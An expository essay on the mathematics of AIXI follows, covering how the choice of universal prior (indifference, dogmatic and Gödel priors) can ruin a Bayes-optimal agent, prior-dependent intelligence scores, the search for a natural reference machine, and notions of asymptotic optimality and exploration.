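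Hutter saw one way a bound of 2^K(μ) could still become useful. Suppose the agent finds the code on a note after 100 steps. The true environment is still complex, but describing it given the history now takes only a few more bits. If the bound could use this remaining complexity in place of K(μ), the limit on errors from that point on would be small. This argument requires the posterior weight of an environment to be about 2^−K, where K is its complexity given the history. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* reports that Bayes' rule does not, in general, turn the standard universal prior into such weights, and describes fixing this as highly important.

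### What Bayes-optimality guarantees in one environment

The limits so far apply to all agents. Bayes-optimality adds a small guarantee, because a Bayes-optimal policy has at least as high a value in the mixture as any other policy, including the policy π* that is optimal in the true environment μ.

Let π be the Bayes-optimal policy and w the prior weight of μ, with all the weights adding up to 1. Since the mixture value is a weighted average and π does at least as well on it as π*,

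w · [V(π*, μ) − V(π, μ)] ≤ sum over all ν other than μ of w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π*, ν)].

The left-hand side is w times the scaled regret in μ. On the right, each difference between two values is at most 1, and the weights add up to 1 − w. Dividing by w gives

scaled regret in μ ≤ (1 − w)/w.

This is a special case of a lemma in Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), which allows any policy in place of π*. If some policy has a scaled regret of at most δ in every environment of the class, the Bayes-optimal policy has a scaled regret of at most δ/w in μ. The lemma is useful when the class is narrow enough for a single policy to do well in every environment. It does not give a useful limit for the class of all computable environments, because the one-attempt locks show that no policy can keep its losses small in all of them.

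For w = 0.8, the bound (1 − w)/w is 0.25. An example with two environments shows that the bound cannot be lower. In the true environment μ, with weight 0.8, action a has value 1 and action b has value 0.75. In the false environment ν, with weight 0.2, a has value 0 and b has value 1. The mixture values are 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8 for a and 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.8 for b. The agent is indifferent, so it may choose b, which gives a scaled regret of 0.25 in μ. If b instead has value 0.76 in μ, the agent strictly prefers b and has a scaled regret of 0.24. The same construction works for any w above 1/2 if b has value 1 − (1 − w)/w in μ.

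At w = 1/2 the bound reaches 1, the largest possible scaled regret, so it guarantees nothing. No better bound is possible at or below this weight, because in the heaven-and-hell pair an agent whose prior gives the true environment half the weight or less may open the wrong door and lose all future reward.

Since the weights add up to 1, at most one environment can have a weight above 1/2. Under any universal prior, the bound is therefore informative for at most one of the infinitely many computable environments. For an environment with a 10-bit description, the bound under the standard universal prior is about 1,000, although scaled regret never exceeds 1.

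The bound becomes more useful if experience raises the weight of the true environment. A Bayes-optimal agent also maximises its value in the mixture after each history h, so the same calculation applies to the posterior weight w(μ | h). Once this weight reaches 0.99, the agent's value is within about 0.01 of the best value still obtainable from h. But the weight may rise too late or not at all. An agent that goes through the wrong door learns at once which environment is the true one, but the best value still obtainable is 0. The agent that always goes right, with weights of 1 to 200 for the two candidates, never observes anything that changes its weights, so the bound for the environment in which left is better stays at 200.

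By the same reasoning, a Bayes-optimal agent instead favors reward in environments with more prior weight. Suppose switching to another policy would change the agent's value in only two environments, one with a 10-bit description and one with a 20-bit description. The simpler one has 1,024 times the weight, so the agent may give up almost all reward in the complex environment to avoid losing a thousandth in the simple one. As Hutter showed, the size of such trade-offs depends on the ratio of the weights, so a different prior can reverse them.

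### What Hutter and Legg concluded about value bounds

Despite these examples, Hutter maintained that AIXI is universally optimal. He argued that the lack of useful bounds in terms of K(μ) is no drawback of AIXI, because no other unbiased agent can have them either. He suggested either studying restricted classes of environments or looking for bounds that depend on further properties of μ. The clicking lock illustrates why either approach could work, since requiring that the agent quickly find out whether each choice was right would exclude the silent lock. But Hutter admitted that a proof requires knowing which bound to prove, and that it was hard even to say which bound to expect for a universally optimal agent.

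In 2009, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* described the bound in Hutter's 2005 book for AIXI with a one-step horizon as too weak to be of practical importance. According to the article, the main difficulty is finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough to be convincing but that some agent can still satisfy. It also says that value bounds for AIXI will probably be weaker than the loss bounds for prediction because AIXI's class of problems is much larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 20-digit lock is exponentially harder to open than a 20-digit sequence is to predict, even though there are equally many of each.

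Legg, whose thesis Hutter supervised, concluded that bounds showing rapid convergence to optimal behaviour are impossible in general, and that one can hope to prove them only for specific classes of environments. At the time, such results existed only for very simple settings. Legg called this a significant weakness in the theory of universal agents, but agreed with Hutter that neither the two doors nor the needle in a haystack shows a design flaw in AIXI, since every general agent fails in both.

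That defence is sound for the doors and the locks, but not for environments where AIXI fails because of its prior and another agent would do well. The bound (1 − w)/w rules out such failures in at most one computable environment.

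## How can the choice of prior ruin a Bayes-optimal agent?

Every agent can fail at the doors and the locks, but a bad prior can also make AIXI fail at tasks that a very simple learner would solve, such as finding the better of two slot machines. Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that do this. One makes the agent indifferent between all its actions, and the other makes it follow a policy that the prior's designer chose in advance. Both priors give positive weight to every computable environment, so the agents that use them count as versions of AIXI.

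### A prior that makes all actions equally good

The first construction needs an agent with a finite lifetime m, meaning the discount weights are zero after step m. It builds the mixture directly from programs for the universal machine. Each program p reads the agent's actions, prints percepts, and has weight 2^−|p|, where |p| is its length in bits.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. Leike and Hutter define a new machine U′ that treats the first m bits of its program as a key and the rest as a program p for U. At step t, U′ flips the agent's action if bit t of the key is 1, leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0, and passes the result to p. U′ is still universal, because with a key of m zeros it runs p exactly as U would.

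Every program for U now has 2^m versions on U′, one for each key. These versions have the same length and therefore the same weight, so in the mixture the key is distributed like m tosses of a fair coin. Whatever the agent does, the action that reaches p is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent cannot learn the key and correct for it, because each step uses a new bit. Percepts in the new mixture therefore do not depend on actions, and every policy has the value that purely random actions have in the old mixture. All policies are Bayes-optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

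Suppose the lifetime is one step and an environment gives reward 1 for action 0 and nothing for action 1. U′ gives equal weight to a second environment with these rewards swapped. Averaged over the two environments, each action has an expected reward of 0.5. The rewards balance in the same way for every other program. If there are more than two actions, the key shifts them cyclically instead of swapping them.

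This *indifference prior* makes every program m bits longer, so for a lifetime of 20 steps, each environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million. The construction also has to fix m in advance, so the theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine stays the same.

### A prior that punishes any departure from a policy

The second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, needs only a few bits and works for an agent with an infinite lifetime. It starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small number ε, and defines an environment ν as follows.

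- As long as all the agent's actions agree with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that differs from π, ν gives reward 0 and a blank observation forever.

This environment belongs to the class, because a program can compute π and approximate ξ from below. Leike and Hutter then form the mixture

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

This mixture of ν and ξ is universal because every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight. The agent's choices depend only on the ratio of the weights on ν and ξ. These weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) when scaled to add up to 1.

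While the agent follows π, the two mixtures and ν give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves these weights unchanged.

Now consider a history h in which the agent has followed π so far. If it continues to follow π, then ν and ξ agree about all future rewards, and the value of doing so is V(π, ξ, h). If it takes any other action, its value is 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. The value of deviating is therefore at most

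(1/(1 + ε)) · 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only Bayes-optimal one.

In his thesis, Leike changes the construction so that the class does not have to contain the mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves the same as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after a deviation. The new prior multiplies the original weights by ε and adds a total weight of 1 − ε to the twins. The value of deviating is then at most ε, and the rest of the argument is the same.

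### A slot machine with an arm that the agent never pulls

A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers, or arms. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.3 on every pull and arm B gives 0.9. Let π be the policy that always pulls A, and let ε be 0.1. The punishing environment ν then has weight 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, and the ordinary mixture ξ has the remaining 0.091.

Suppose also that the expected reward of A under ξ is never below 0.1 per step. As the agent pulls A, this expectation converges to the correct value, 0.3. The value of pulling B is at most 0.091, reached only if ξ assigns probability 1 to B leading to reward 1 at every step. If the expected reward under ξ were the correct 0.9 per step, the value would be 0.082. The agent therefore never pulls B. After 1,000 steps, its total reward is 600 less than the best policy's, and the weights of ν and ξ are still 0.909 and 0.091.

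A more patient agent would do the same. In the earlier example with weights of 1 to 200, a discount factor closer to 1 would have made the agent try left, because it would have lost at most 0.3 in expected reward on one trial. In ν, however, the agent loses all future reward if it pulls B once. A longer horizon increases the potential gain from B in ξ and the loss in ν by the same proportion, so the limit of ε/(1 + ε) holds for every discount function.

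For a predictor, the same change of prior would add only ln 11 ≈ 2.4 to the limit on total squared error.

### Why experience does not refute the threat

The agent cannot learn from arm A's payments that the threat is false, because the false environment ν takes its predictions for A from ξ, which adapts to whatever A pays. If A suddenly started to pay 0.5, ν and ξ would have given that payment the same probability, so their relative weights would stay the same. If ν instead made its own prediction of 0.2 per pull, the first payment of 0.3 would rule it out.

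The agent can distinguish ν from ξ only by departing from π. A single pull of B would be enough, because ν assigns probability 0 to a reward of 0.9 after that pull. The weight of ν would drop to zero, and from then on the agent would act like AIXI with the ordinary mixture ξ. The agent can calculate all this in advance, but it still does not pull B, because by its own weights the chance of ending up with nothing is about 91 percent.

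Past experience with B may not help either, because π can be any computable policy. For example, π could pull B for the first 1,000 steps and A forever after. An agent with the dogmatic prior for this policy earns 0.9 on each of the first 1,000 steps. At step 1,001, it still gives a weight of 0.909 to an environment in which one more pull of B leads to reward 0 forever. If the expected reward from A under ξ is more than 0.1 per step from then on, the agent switches to A and never returns to B. Making the agent try every arm during training therefore removes the threats it tests, but not those that begin when the training ends.

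### When the agent breaks out

The agent can leave π only when the expected value of π is ε or less, and even then it may stay. Suppose arm A starts to yield 0.05 instead of 0.3. As ξ is updated on these rewards, the expected value of following π falls to about 0.05. If B's expected reward under ξ is 0.9 per step, deviating has an expected value of 0.082, so the agent pulls B and discovers that the threat was false. If B's expected reward is only 0.5, deviating has an expected value of 0.045, and the agent stays with A.

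The designer of the prior can lower the threshold ε, and each halving adds about one bit of program length. Setting ε = 0.001 takes about ten bits, and the agent then stays with an arm that yields a reward of 0.002 per pull, provided that the arm's expected reward under ξ never falls below 0.001.

### AIXI as an imitator of any computable policy

The theorem about the dogmatic prior does not cover histories after which π has almost no value. Leike and Hutter use discounting to remove this limitation. With a discount factor of 0.99, AIXI only has to copy π for 459 steps (the effective horizon) to keep its value within 0.01 of π's in every environment.

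There are finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, so some positive ε is smaller than all these values. A dogmatic prior with this ε makes AIXI copy π for all 459 steps, whatever percepts it receives. The same argument works for any margin and discount function. For every computable policy, there is a universal prior with which AIXI achieves almost exactly that policy's value in every environment, including incomputable ones. ε may have to be extremely small, so imitation can require many more bits than in the slot machine example.

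For an agent with a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact. Each policy has its own universal prior that makes it the only Bayes-optimal policy for the agent's whole life, as long as the agent follows it. The indifference prior, by comparison, makes all policies optimal at once. We therefore cannot predict anything about what a short-lived agent will do from knowing only that it is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

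These theorems prove that some universal priors are harmful, but not that all of them are. Leike and Hutter call the machines that define the harmful priors unnatural. Orseau's earlier result covers AIXI with any universal prior, but it concerns only whether the agent becomes optimal in the limit.

### Simple tasks and the exception for ergodic environments

AIXI with a dogmatic prior does not succeed in every sequence prediction task, every bandit and every Markov decision process (a fully observable environment with the Markov property). Leike and Hutter examine these simple environments because AIXI could fail in some computable environments and still succeed in all the simple ones.

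In sequence prediction, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy π that gets only every third bit right. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of π is about 0.33 at every point in the cycle, even just before two wrong guesses. A dogmatic prior with ε below that value can therefore keep AIXI on π.

With a horizon of one step, the same prior no longer forces the agent to copy π's wrong guesses once ξ has learned the sequence. Before each wrong guess, the value of following π is then close to 0, which is below ε.

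In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives a nonzero expected reward, and in a bandit it can keep AIXI on any arm that does. This can happen even if the true environment is easy and contains no traps, because all the damage comes from false environments in the agent's mixture. The problem also affects Bayesian agents with much smaller environment classes than AIXI's. According to Leike, a designer who can choose the prior weights freely can build a dogmatic prior over any class of environments that do not allow recovery from mistakes.

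Ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every mistake can be undone, are an exception. A Bayes-optimal agent for this class becomes optimal in the limit if its effective horizon grows without bound. Leike stresses that the agent's mixture must contain only ergodic processes. AIXI gives weight to all computable environments, so a threat of permanent punishment can still control its actions even when its true environment is ergodic.

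The growing horizon matters because, with a fixed horizon, a long temporary punishment can have the same effect as a permanent one. Suppose that in a false environment, pulling B leads to 1,000 steps with reward 0 and then back to the slot machine. For an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99, these steps carry 99.996 percent of the remaining weight. The agent has almost as much to lose as from an eternity without reward, so a prior that favours this environment can keep it on A forever. With the discount weights 1/t², the same punishment carries only about 0.1 percent of the remaining weight at step one million. By then, the agent has very little to lose by trying B, so it pulls B if B's expected reward under ξ is substantially higher than A's.

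### A prior that disables a computable version of AIXI

Leike adds a third construction, the *Gödel prior*, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs up to a certain length and limits each one's computing time per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the value it will achieve. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the program never overestimates its value, and it then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate.

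The Gödel prior uses a machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, while it runs any other program. If the search succeeds, the machine outputs a value of 2, even though true values never exceed 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary universal machine. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the value of 2 will never appear, so it cannot certify any program. AIXItl's list of accepted programs stays empty, whatever its limits on time, program length and proof length. No program becomes longer on the new machine, so the change does not increase complexity.

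### Intelligence scores that depend on the prior

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

sum over all ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν),

with all values measured from the first step. This sum is the value of π in the mixture. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score by definition, as long as the test uses the same prior as the agent.

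No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains one environment that always gives reward 0 and another that always gives reward 1. A policy that minimises expected reward in the mixture gets the lowest score. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score a policy can achieve, including the lowest and the highest. A table of the first few hundred or thousand actions is enough if later rewards carry little weight.

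Leike and Hutter combine this fact with the dogmatic prior. They fix the prior for the test and choose a computable policy that scores within 0.005 of the minimum. They then give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it imitate this policy to within 0.005 in every environment. AIXI therefore scores within 0.01 of the minimum, although it would be the most intelligent agent in a test that used its own prior.

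Changing the prior used in the test can also give a useless policy an excellent score. For a policy that always does nothing, there is a prior with which AIXI imitates the policy to within 0.01. When the test uses this prior, AIXI has the highest score, and the policy scores within 0.01 of it because it achieves almost the same value as AIXI in every environment. The same is true of any other computable policy under a suitable prior.

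The earlier mixture, which puts 99 percent of its weight on a single environment, is an extreme case. In a test with that prior, all of a policy's actions after the first can together change its score by at most 0.01.

These results also apply to *balanced Pareto optimality*, which Hutter proved for AIXI in 2002. A policy has this property if no other policy achieves a higher weighted average value over all environments. Leike shows that this is the same as having the highest Legg–Hutter score, so it depends on the prior in the same way.

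### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Ordinary Pareto optimality is defined without a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so Hutter's result does not supply the prior-free guarantee that the scores lack.

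Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose that a policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Since the two policies differ, they must take different actions after some history that both can produce. Leike and Hutter define a "buddy environment" that first repeats the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and reward 0 forever otherwise. π does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well in every environment.

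The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike extends the result to stochastic policies, for which the buddy environment rewards an action that π takes with higher probability than its rival does.

Pareto optimality can exclude bad policies when the class of environments is small. In the two-step example with left and right, one policy goes left first, then switches to right if it gets reward 1 and repeats left if it gets 0. Its expected total reward is 1.36 in ν₁ and 0.46 in ν₂. A second policy also starts with left, but repeats it after a success and switches after a failure. It gets 1.54 and 0.64, so the first policy is not Pareto optimal in the class that contains only ν₁ and ν₂. But the class of all computable environments also contains one where left gives reward 1 on the first step and only a switch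 to right gives reward 1 on the second. The first policy gets 2 there and the second gets 1, so neither is at least as good as the other in every environment of that class.

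## Can a better choice of prior settle the matter?

Leike and Hutter call the machines that define their bad priors unnatural. If a clear criterion could exclude such machines, AIXI might have a reward guarantee for all the remaining priors. Others keep the prior and either deny that a prior can be wrong or rely on training to correct it.

### The search for a natural machine

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that identifying natural universal machines is the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

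The designer could choose a simple machine. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the paper that introduced the Legg–Hutter score, suggests limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. It predicts that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions picking the machine with the fewest states. But the number of states depends on the type of machine, for example on how many tapes it has, so the designer must choose a type first. No theorem shows that AIXI does well with a small machine, and a false threat could still be among the machine's shortest programs.

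*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) also considers a more complex machine that includes three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Many strange environments would then need long programs. However, the designer would have to know a good deal about the true environment in advance, and a universal agent was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

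In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) looks for a criterion that requires no such knowledge. He starts with a string s of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine has no short program for s, so a random program prints s with probability about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, but a random program prints s on it with probability at least one half. It can simulate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate it, because the program has to contain s.

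Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate, and he used a random walk to measure this. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine then processes the rest of its input as some other machine would process a whole program, and the walk moves to that machine. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk uses that bit. In the example, the walk goes from the second machine to the ordinary one in a single step but is very unlikely to come back soon. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would form a stationary distribution. They could serve as weights for an average over all machines, so nobody would have to choose one.

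No such distribution exists. Müller constructs universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits. If all i bits are 0, it continues as an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it continues as Mᵢ₊₁. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore stays in this sequence forever with a probability of at least

½ · ¾ · ⅞ · … ≈ 0.289.

Because the walk can reach M₁ from every universal machine, it eventually leaves every machine for good, and each machine's long-run share is zero.

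Müller gives a second, more general argument. Suppose a computable rule renames the outputs of all machines, for example by swapping s with a string of a million zeros. If one machine can simulate another using certain extra bits, the renamed version of the first can simulate the renamed version of the second using the same bits. A criterion based only on simulation therefore cannot distinguish a machine from its renamed version, even if the renamed version has a very short program for s. A stationary distribution would have to give both the same weight. There are infinitely many such renamings, so the weights could not add up to 1.

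Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a fixed string of bits makes every machine in the set restart as one particular machine. But someone has to choose the string and the machine, and renaming turns any such set into another equally good one. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave this kind of ambiguity.

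Even a natural universal Turing machine would not by itself give AIXI a reward guarantee. Orseau's result that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment holds for every universal prior, and so do the limits shown by the door and lock examples.

### Short compilers in both directions

A designer could instead pick an ordinary reference machine U and accept another machine only if each can run the other's programs with a short compiler. This would exclude Müller's second machine, since U needs about a million bits to simulate it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their own bad machines:

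| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on U | Bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π and threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The requirement rules out the indifference prior if the agent lives long enough. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every program on the bad machine starts with a 1,000-bit key, so a limit of 100 bits would exclude that machine.

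Requiring short compilers between the machines does not work against the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.1, −log₂ ε is about 3.3, so the bad machine needs only 4 extra bits to run U's programs. The length of the compiler in the other direction depends mainly on how complex π is. A policy that requires a table of 1,000 arbitrary actions would make it long, but "always pull arm A" takes only a few bits to describe. The requirement therefore excludes only complicated dogmas, and simple ones can do just as much harm.

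A stricter limit on the length of the second compiler would force ε to be larger. But the limit would have to be one bit to exclude every dogmatic prior that the theorem allows for an arm that pays 0.3, because ε = 0.25 needs only two bits. Hardly any machine other than U would meet that limit.

The choice of U is also open. Leike and Hutter object that the requirement "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine. If the dogmatic machine is the reference, it meets the requirement, and so does the ordinary machine, because the compilers between them are short in both directions.

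### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Legg and Veness built a practical intelligence test that samples random programs as environments. The first bit of each program determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards. As a result, an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero on a scale from −100 to 100, which corresponds to 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1 used here. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this property a natural choice.

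*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves a more general result for symmetric machines. Each policy has a mirror policy, which acts as the original would if all rewards had the opposite sign. If a policy scores x on a scale centred on zero, its mirror scores −x. A policy that ignores rewards is its own mirror, so it scores zero. This applies to "do nothing" and "always pull A", which can get excellent scores on a suitably chosen asymmetric machine.

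Symmetry also weakens the simplest dogmatic priors. For every environment that gives reward 0 forever after a departure from π, a mirror environment with the same weight gives reward 1 forever. Suppose each has weight 0.45 and a symmetric ordinary mixture ξ has the remaining 0.1. As long as the agent follows π, the two environments predict the same percepts, so their weights remain equal. The value of departing is therefore at least 0.45, and an agent that gets a reward of 0.3 from arm A tries arm B.

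A small change to the construction restores the dogma. Let ρ be an environment that gives the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. From the second step on, ρ responds to any departure with a constant reward that depends on the first reward the agent received:

- If the first reward was above 1/2, the agent gets 0 forever.
- If it was below 1/2, the agent gets 1 forever.
- If it was exactly 1/2, the agent gets 1/2 forever.

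Reversing all rewards swaps the first two cases and leaves the third unchanged, so ρ stays the same. The prior with weight 0.9 on ρ and 0.1 on ξ is therefore symmetric, and a random policy scores exactly 1/2.

Suppose arm A gives reward 0.6 and arm B gives reward 0.9, and let π pull A at every step from the second on. The first reward is above 1/2 whichever arm the agent pulls, so ρ will give reward 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The value of pulling B is therefore at most 0.1, and the agent pulls A forever as long as the expected reward of A under ξ stays above 0.1. Symmetry constrains averages over all environments before the agent has observed anything, but a single observed reward can be enough to remove the balance.

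### The prior as a statement of belief or preference

Subjectivists reply that a prior represents what the agent or its designer believes, so it makes no sense to ask for optimality under any other prior. Someone who thinks that pulling B has a 91 percent chance of ending all reward is right not to pull it. In 2009, Hutter wrote that one can regard AIXI as Bayes-optimal by construction, in the same sense as John Gittins's solution to the bandit problem, which maximises expected discounted reward given a prior for each arm. Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment would then show how much harder the task becomes when the environment is unknown, rather than prove that AIXI is optimal. But Hutter called this position the "easy way out" and did not rely on it. He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine, though he had no proof, and Leike and Hutter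 refuted that expectation six years later.

Another version of the reply interprets the weights as how much the agent cares about each environment. The agent's choices are consistent with reading the weights either this way or as probabilities, because the value of a policy in the mixture is the sum of the terms w(ν) · V(π, ν). Doubling an environment's weight while halving all its rewards leaves every choice the same. On this view, an agent with the dogmatic prior cares mostly about environments in which B is disastrous, and observing the true environment cannot show that its preferences are mistaken.

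*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* applies a similar idea to intelligence scores. It suggests that dependence on the machine could be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. By contrast, *Universal Intelligence* claimed in 2007 that the score does not depend on any subjective criteria.

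The subjectivist reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up any claim about reward in the true environment. It also means giving up the idea that AIXI describes one particular way of behaving, because almost any computable policy is nearly optimal under some universal prior. The reply assumes that the prior expresses someone's beliefs or preferences, but a designer who picks a programming language and assigns weights by program length has not considered most of the environments that receive weight. If the resulting prior is dogmatic, the designer would probably reject it on learning what it implies.

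Leike and Hutter conclude from the same mathematics that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Subjectivists think a relative theory is all one can ask for, while Leike and Hutter end their paper by asking what a good optimality criterion would be.

Genewein and colleagues also state AIXI's optimality relative to the universal prior, but they call this prior "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. Those principles may justify giving more weight to shorter programs, but they do not determine which universal machine should run the programs. Genewein and colleagues note that many regard the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. That is fair for prediction, but a dogmatic prior can reduce an agent's reward even in the limit.

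### A guided learning phase

Training might remove the effects of a bad prior. Legg and Veness claim that AIXI will get a high score on any reference machine if it can train on sample environments before the test. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Operators could also override the agent's choices for a while to make it try actions it would otherwise avoid.

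Forcing the agent to pull B once refutes the threat in the slot machine example but not threats that begin later, so the length of the training matters. Suppose the operators make the agent pull both arms for N steps. For a fixed prior, the total weight of all threats that begin after step N goes to zero as N grows, because the weights add up to at most 1. When N is large enough, these threats have too little weight, compared with the true environment, to keep the agent away from B.

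Every prior therefore has a phase long enough to remove threats of this kind, but no single length is enough for all priors. For a phase of any length N, some dogmatic prior gives high weight to a threat that begins at step N + 1. The operators cannot recognise the problem from the agent's performance during training, because an agent with such a prior may predict every reward correctly up to that step. Even the standard universal prior can give fairly high weight to a threat in the distant future, such as one that begins at step 10¹⁰⁰, because that number has a much shorter description than most smaller numbers.

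Longer training does not help with actions that the operators will never allow. Suppose a false candidate environment matches the real world, except that driving off a certain cliff gives a robot reward 1 forever. If the operators always stop the robot before the cliff, every observation has the same probability in both environments, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If they let it drive off, they lose the robot. A verbal warning also leaves the ratio unchanged if both environments give it the same probability.

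To work for any prior, the learning phase would have to test every false threat or promise that could seriously mislead the agent later. The agent would have to run each test in the situation where the threat or promise applies, without entering a real trap. Where such tests are impossible, the prior has to give these false threats and promises little weight, so the designer still has to choose a good prior. Theorems about agents with a mentor or adviser add assumptions about that mentor or adviser.

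It remains an open problem whether some universal machines are better than others for agents, or whether a good curriculum can make up for the differences. A related open problem is to determine when a short sequence of observations brings the posterior weights from one machine close to those from another.

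## What can be promised in the limit, and why does AIXI miss it?

A bad prior would matter less if its influence always faded with experience. The agent might lose a lot of reward at first, but it would eventually act as well from its current history as an agent that knows the true environment. A guarantee of this for every prior would not limit how long it takes. AIXI lacks even this guarantee, and dogmatic priors are not the only reason.

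### Strong, mean and weak optimality

Let hₜ be the history before step t, and let V*(μ, hₜ) be the optimal value in the true environment μ after that history. The shortfall of a policy π at step t is

Dₜ = V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ).

A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in each of them. This definition has several versions because a random quantity can converge in several ways. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

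| Version | Condition, for every environment μ in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | Dₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| Strong up to ε | lim sup Dₜ ≤ ε with probability 1 |
| In mean | E[Dₜ] → 0 |
| Weak | (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |

The lim sup condition means the shortfall eventually stays below any number larger than ε. Convergence in mean averages over all histories the policy could have produced by step t, while weak optimality averages over the steps of a single history. Strong optimality implies the other three versions.

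Each version compares the agent's value with the best value still obtainable from the history it has reached, so an agent that has gone through the door to hell has a shortfall of zero. An agent has an every-prior limit if it meets one of these conditions in all computable environments, whichever universal prior it starts with.

### An agent that tests ever more rarely

Suppose the action "up" always gives reward 1/2, "down" always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent plays up except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it tests down. At each test its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, so it is not strongly optimal. But it is weakly optimal in this environment. Each test lowers the value at its own step and, by smaller and smaller amounts, at earlier steps, for a total of at most 0.5. By step one million the agent has made 19 tests, so its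 average shortfall is below 0.00001.

Now suppose the agent starts tests at random, with probability 1/t at step t, and each test consists of playing down twice. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent keeps testing forever with probability 1. The probability that it is testing at step t goes to zero as t grows, so it is optimal in mean. It is still not strongly optimal, because after the first down in each test it is committed to a second, and its shortfall at that point is at least 0.005.

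If each random test lasts only one step, the agent becomes strongly optimal in this environment, even though it never stops testing. The value after a history is an average over future coin tosses, and each toss has only a small chance of starting a test.

### How a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

AIXI explores only when it expects to gain more reward than it loses, so it can stop exploring while better rewards remain undiscovered. In an example with the same two actions, the agent considers infinitely many environments. In μ, down gives 0 forever. In νₖ, down gives 0 before step k and 1 from step k on. The prior gives μ a weight of 1/2 and νₖ a weight of 2^−(k+1), so the weights add up to 1.

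If a test at step 7 gives reward 0, it rules out ν₁ to ν₇, and the remaining νₖ together have posterior probability 1/129. Further tests can gain at most 0.5 in those environments, or 0.5/129 ≈ 0.0039 in expectation. The next test would lose 0.005 in reward in μ, or about 0.00496 in expectation, so the agent never tests again. After a failed test at step 6, the remaining νₖ together have posterior probability 1/65, so one more test is still worthwhile at some later step. The agent therefore makes its last test at step 7 or later and plays up forever after.

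If the true environment is ν₁₀₀₀, the agent may have stopped testing long before down becomes the better action. If so, it gets only half of the obtainable reward at every step from step 1,000 on, even though no environment in this prior punishes the agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) works through a similar case, in which the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early but never explores again after it has explored at step 100 or later.

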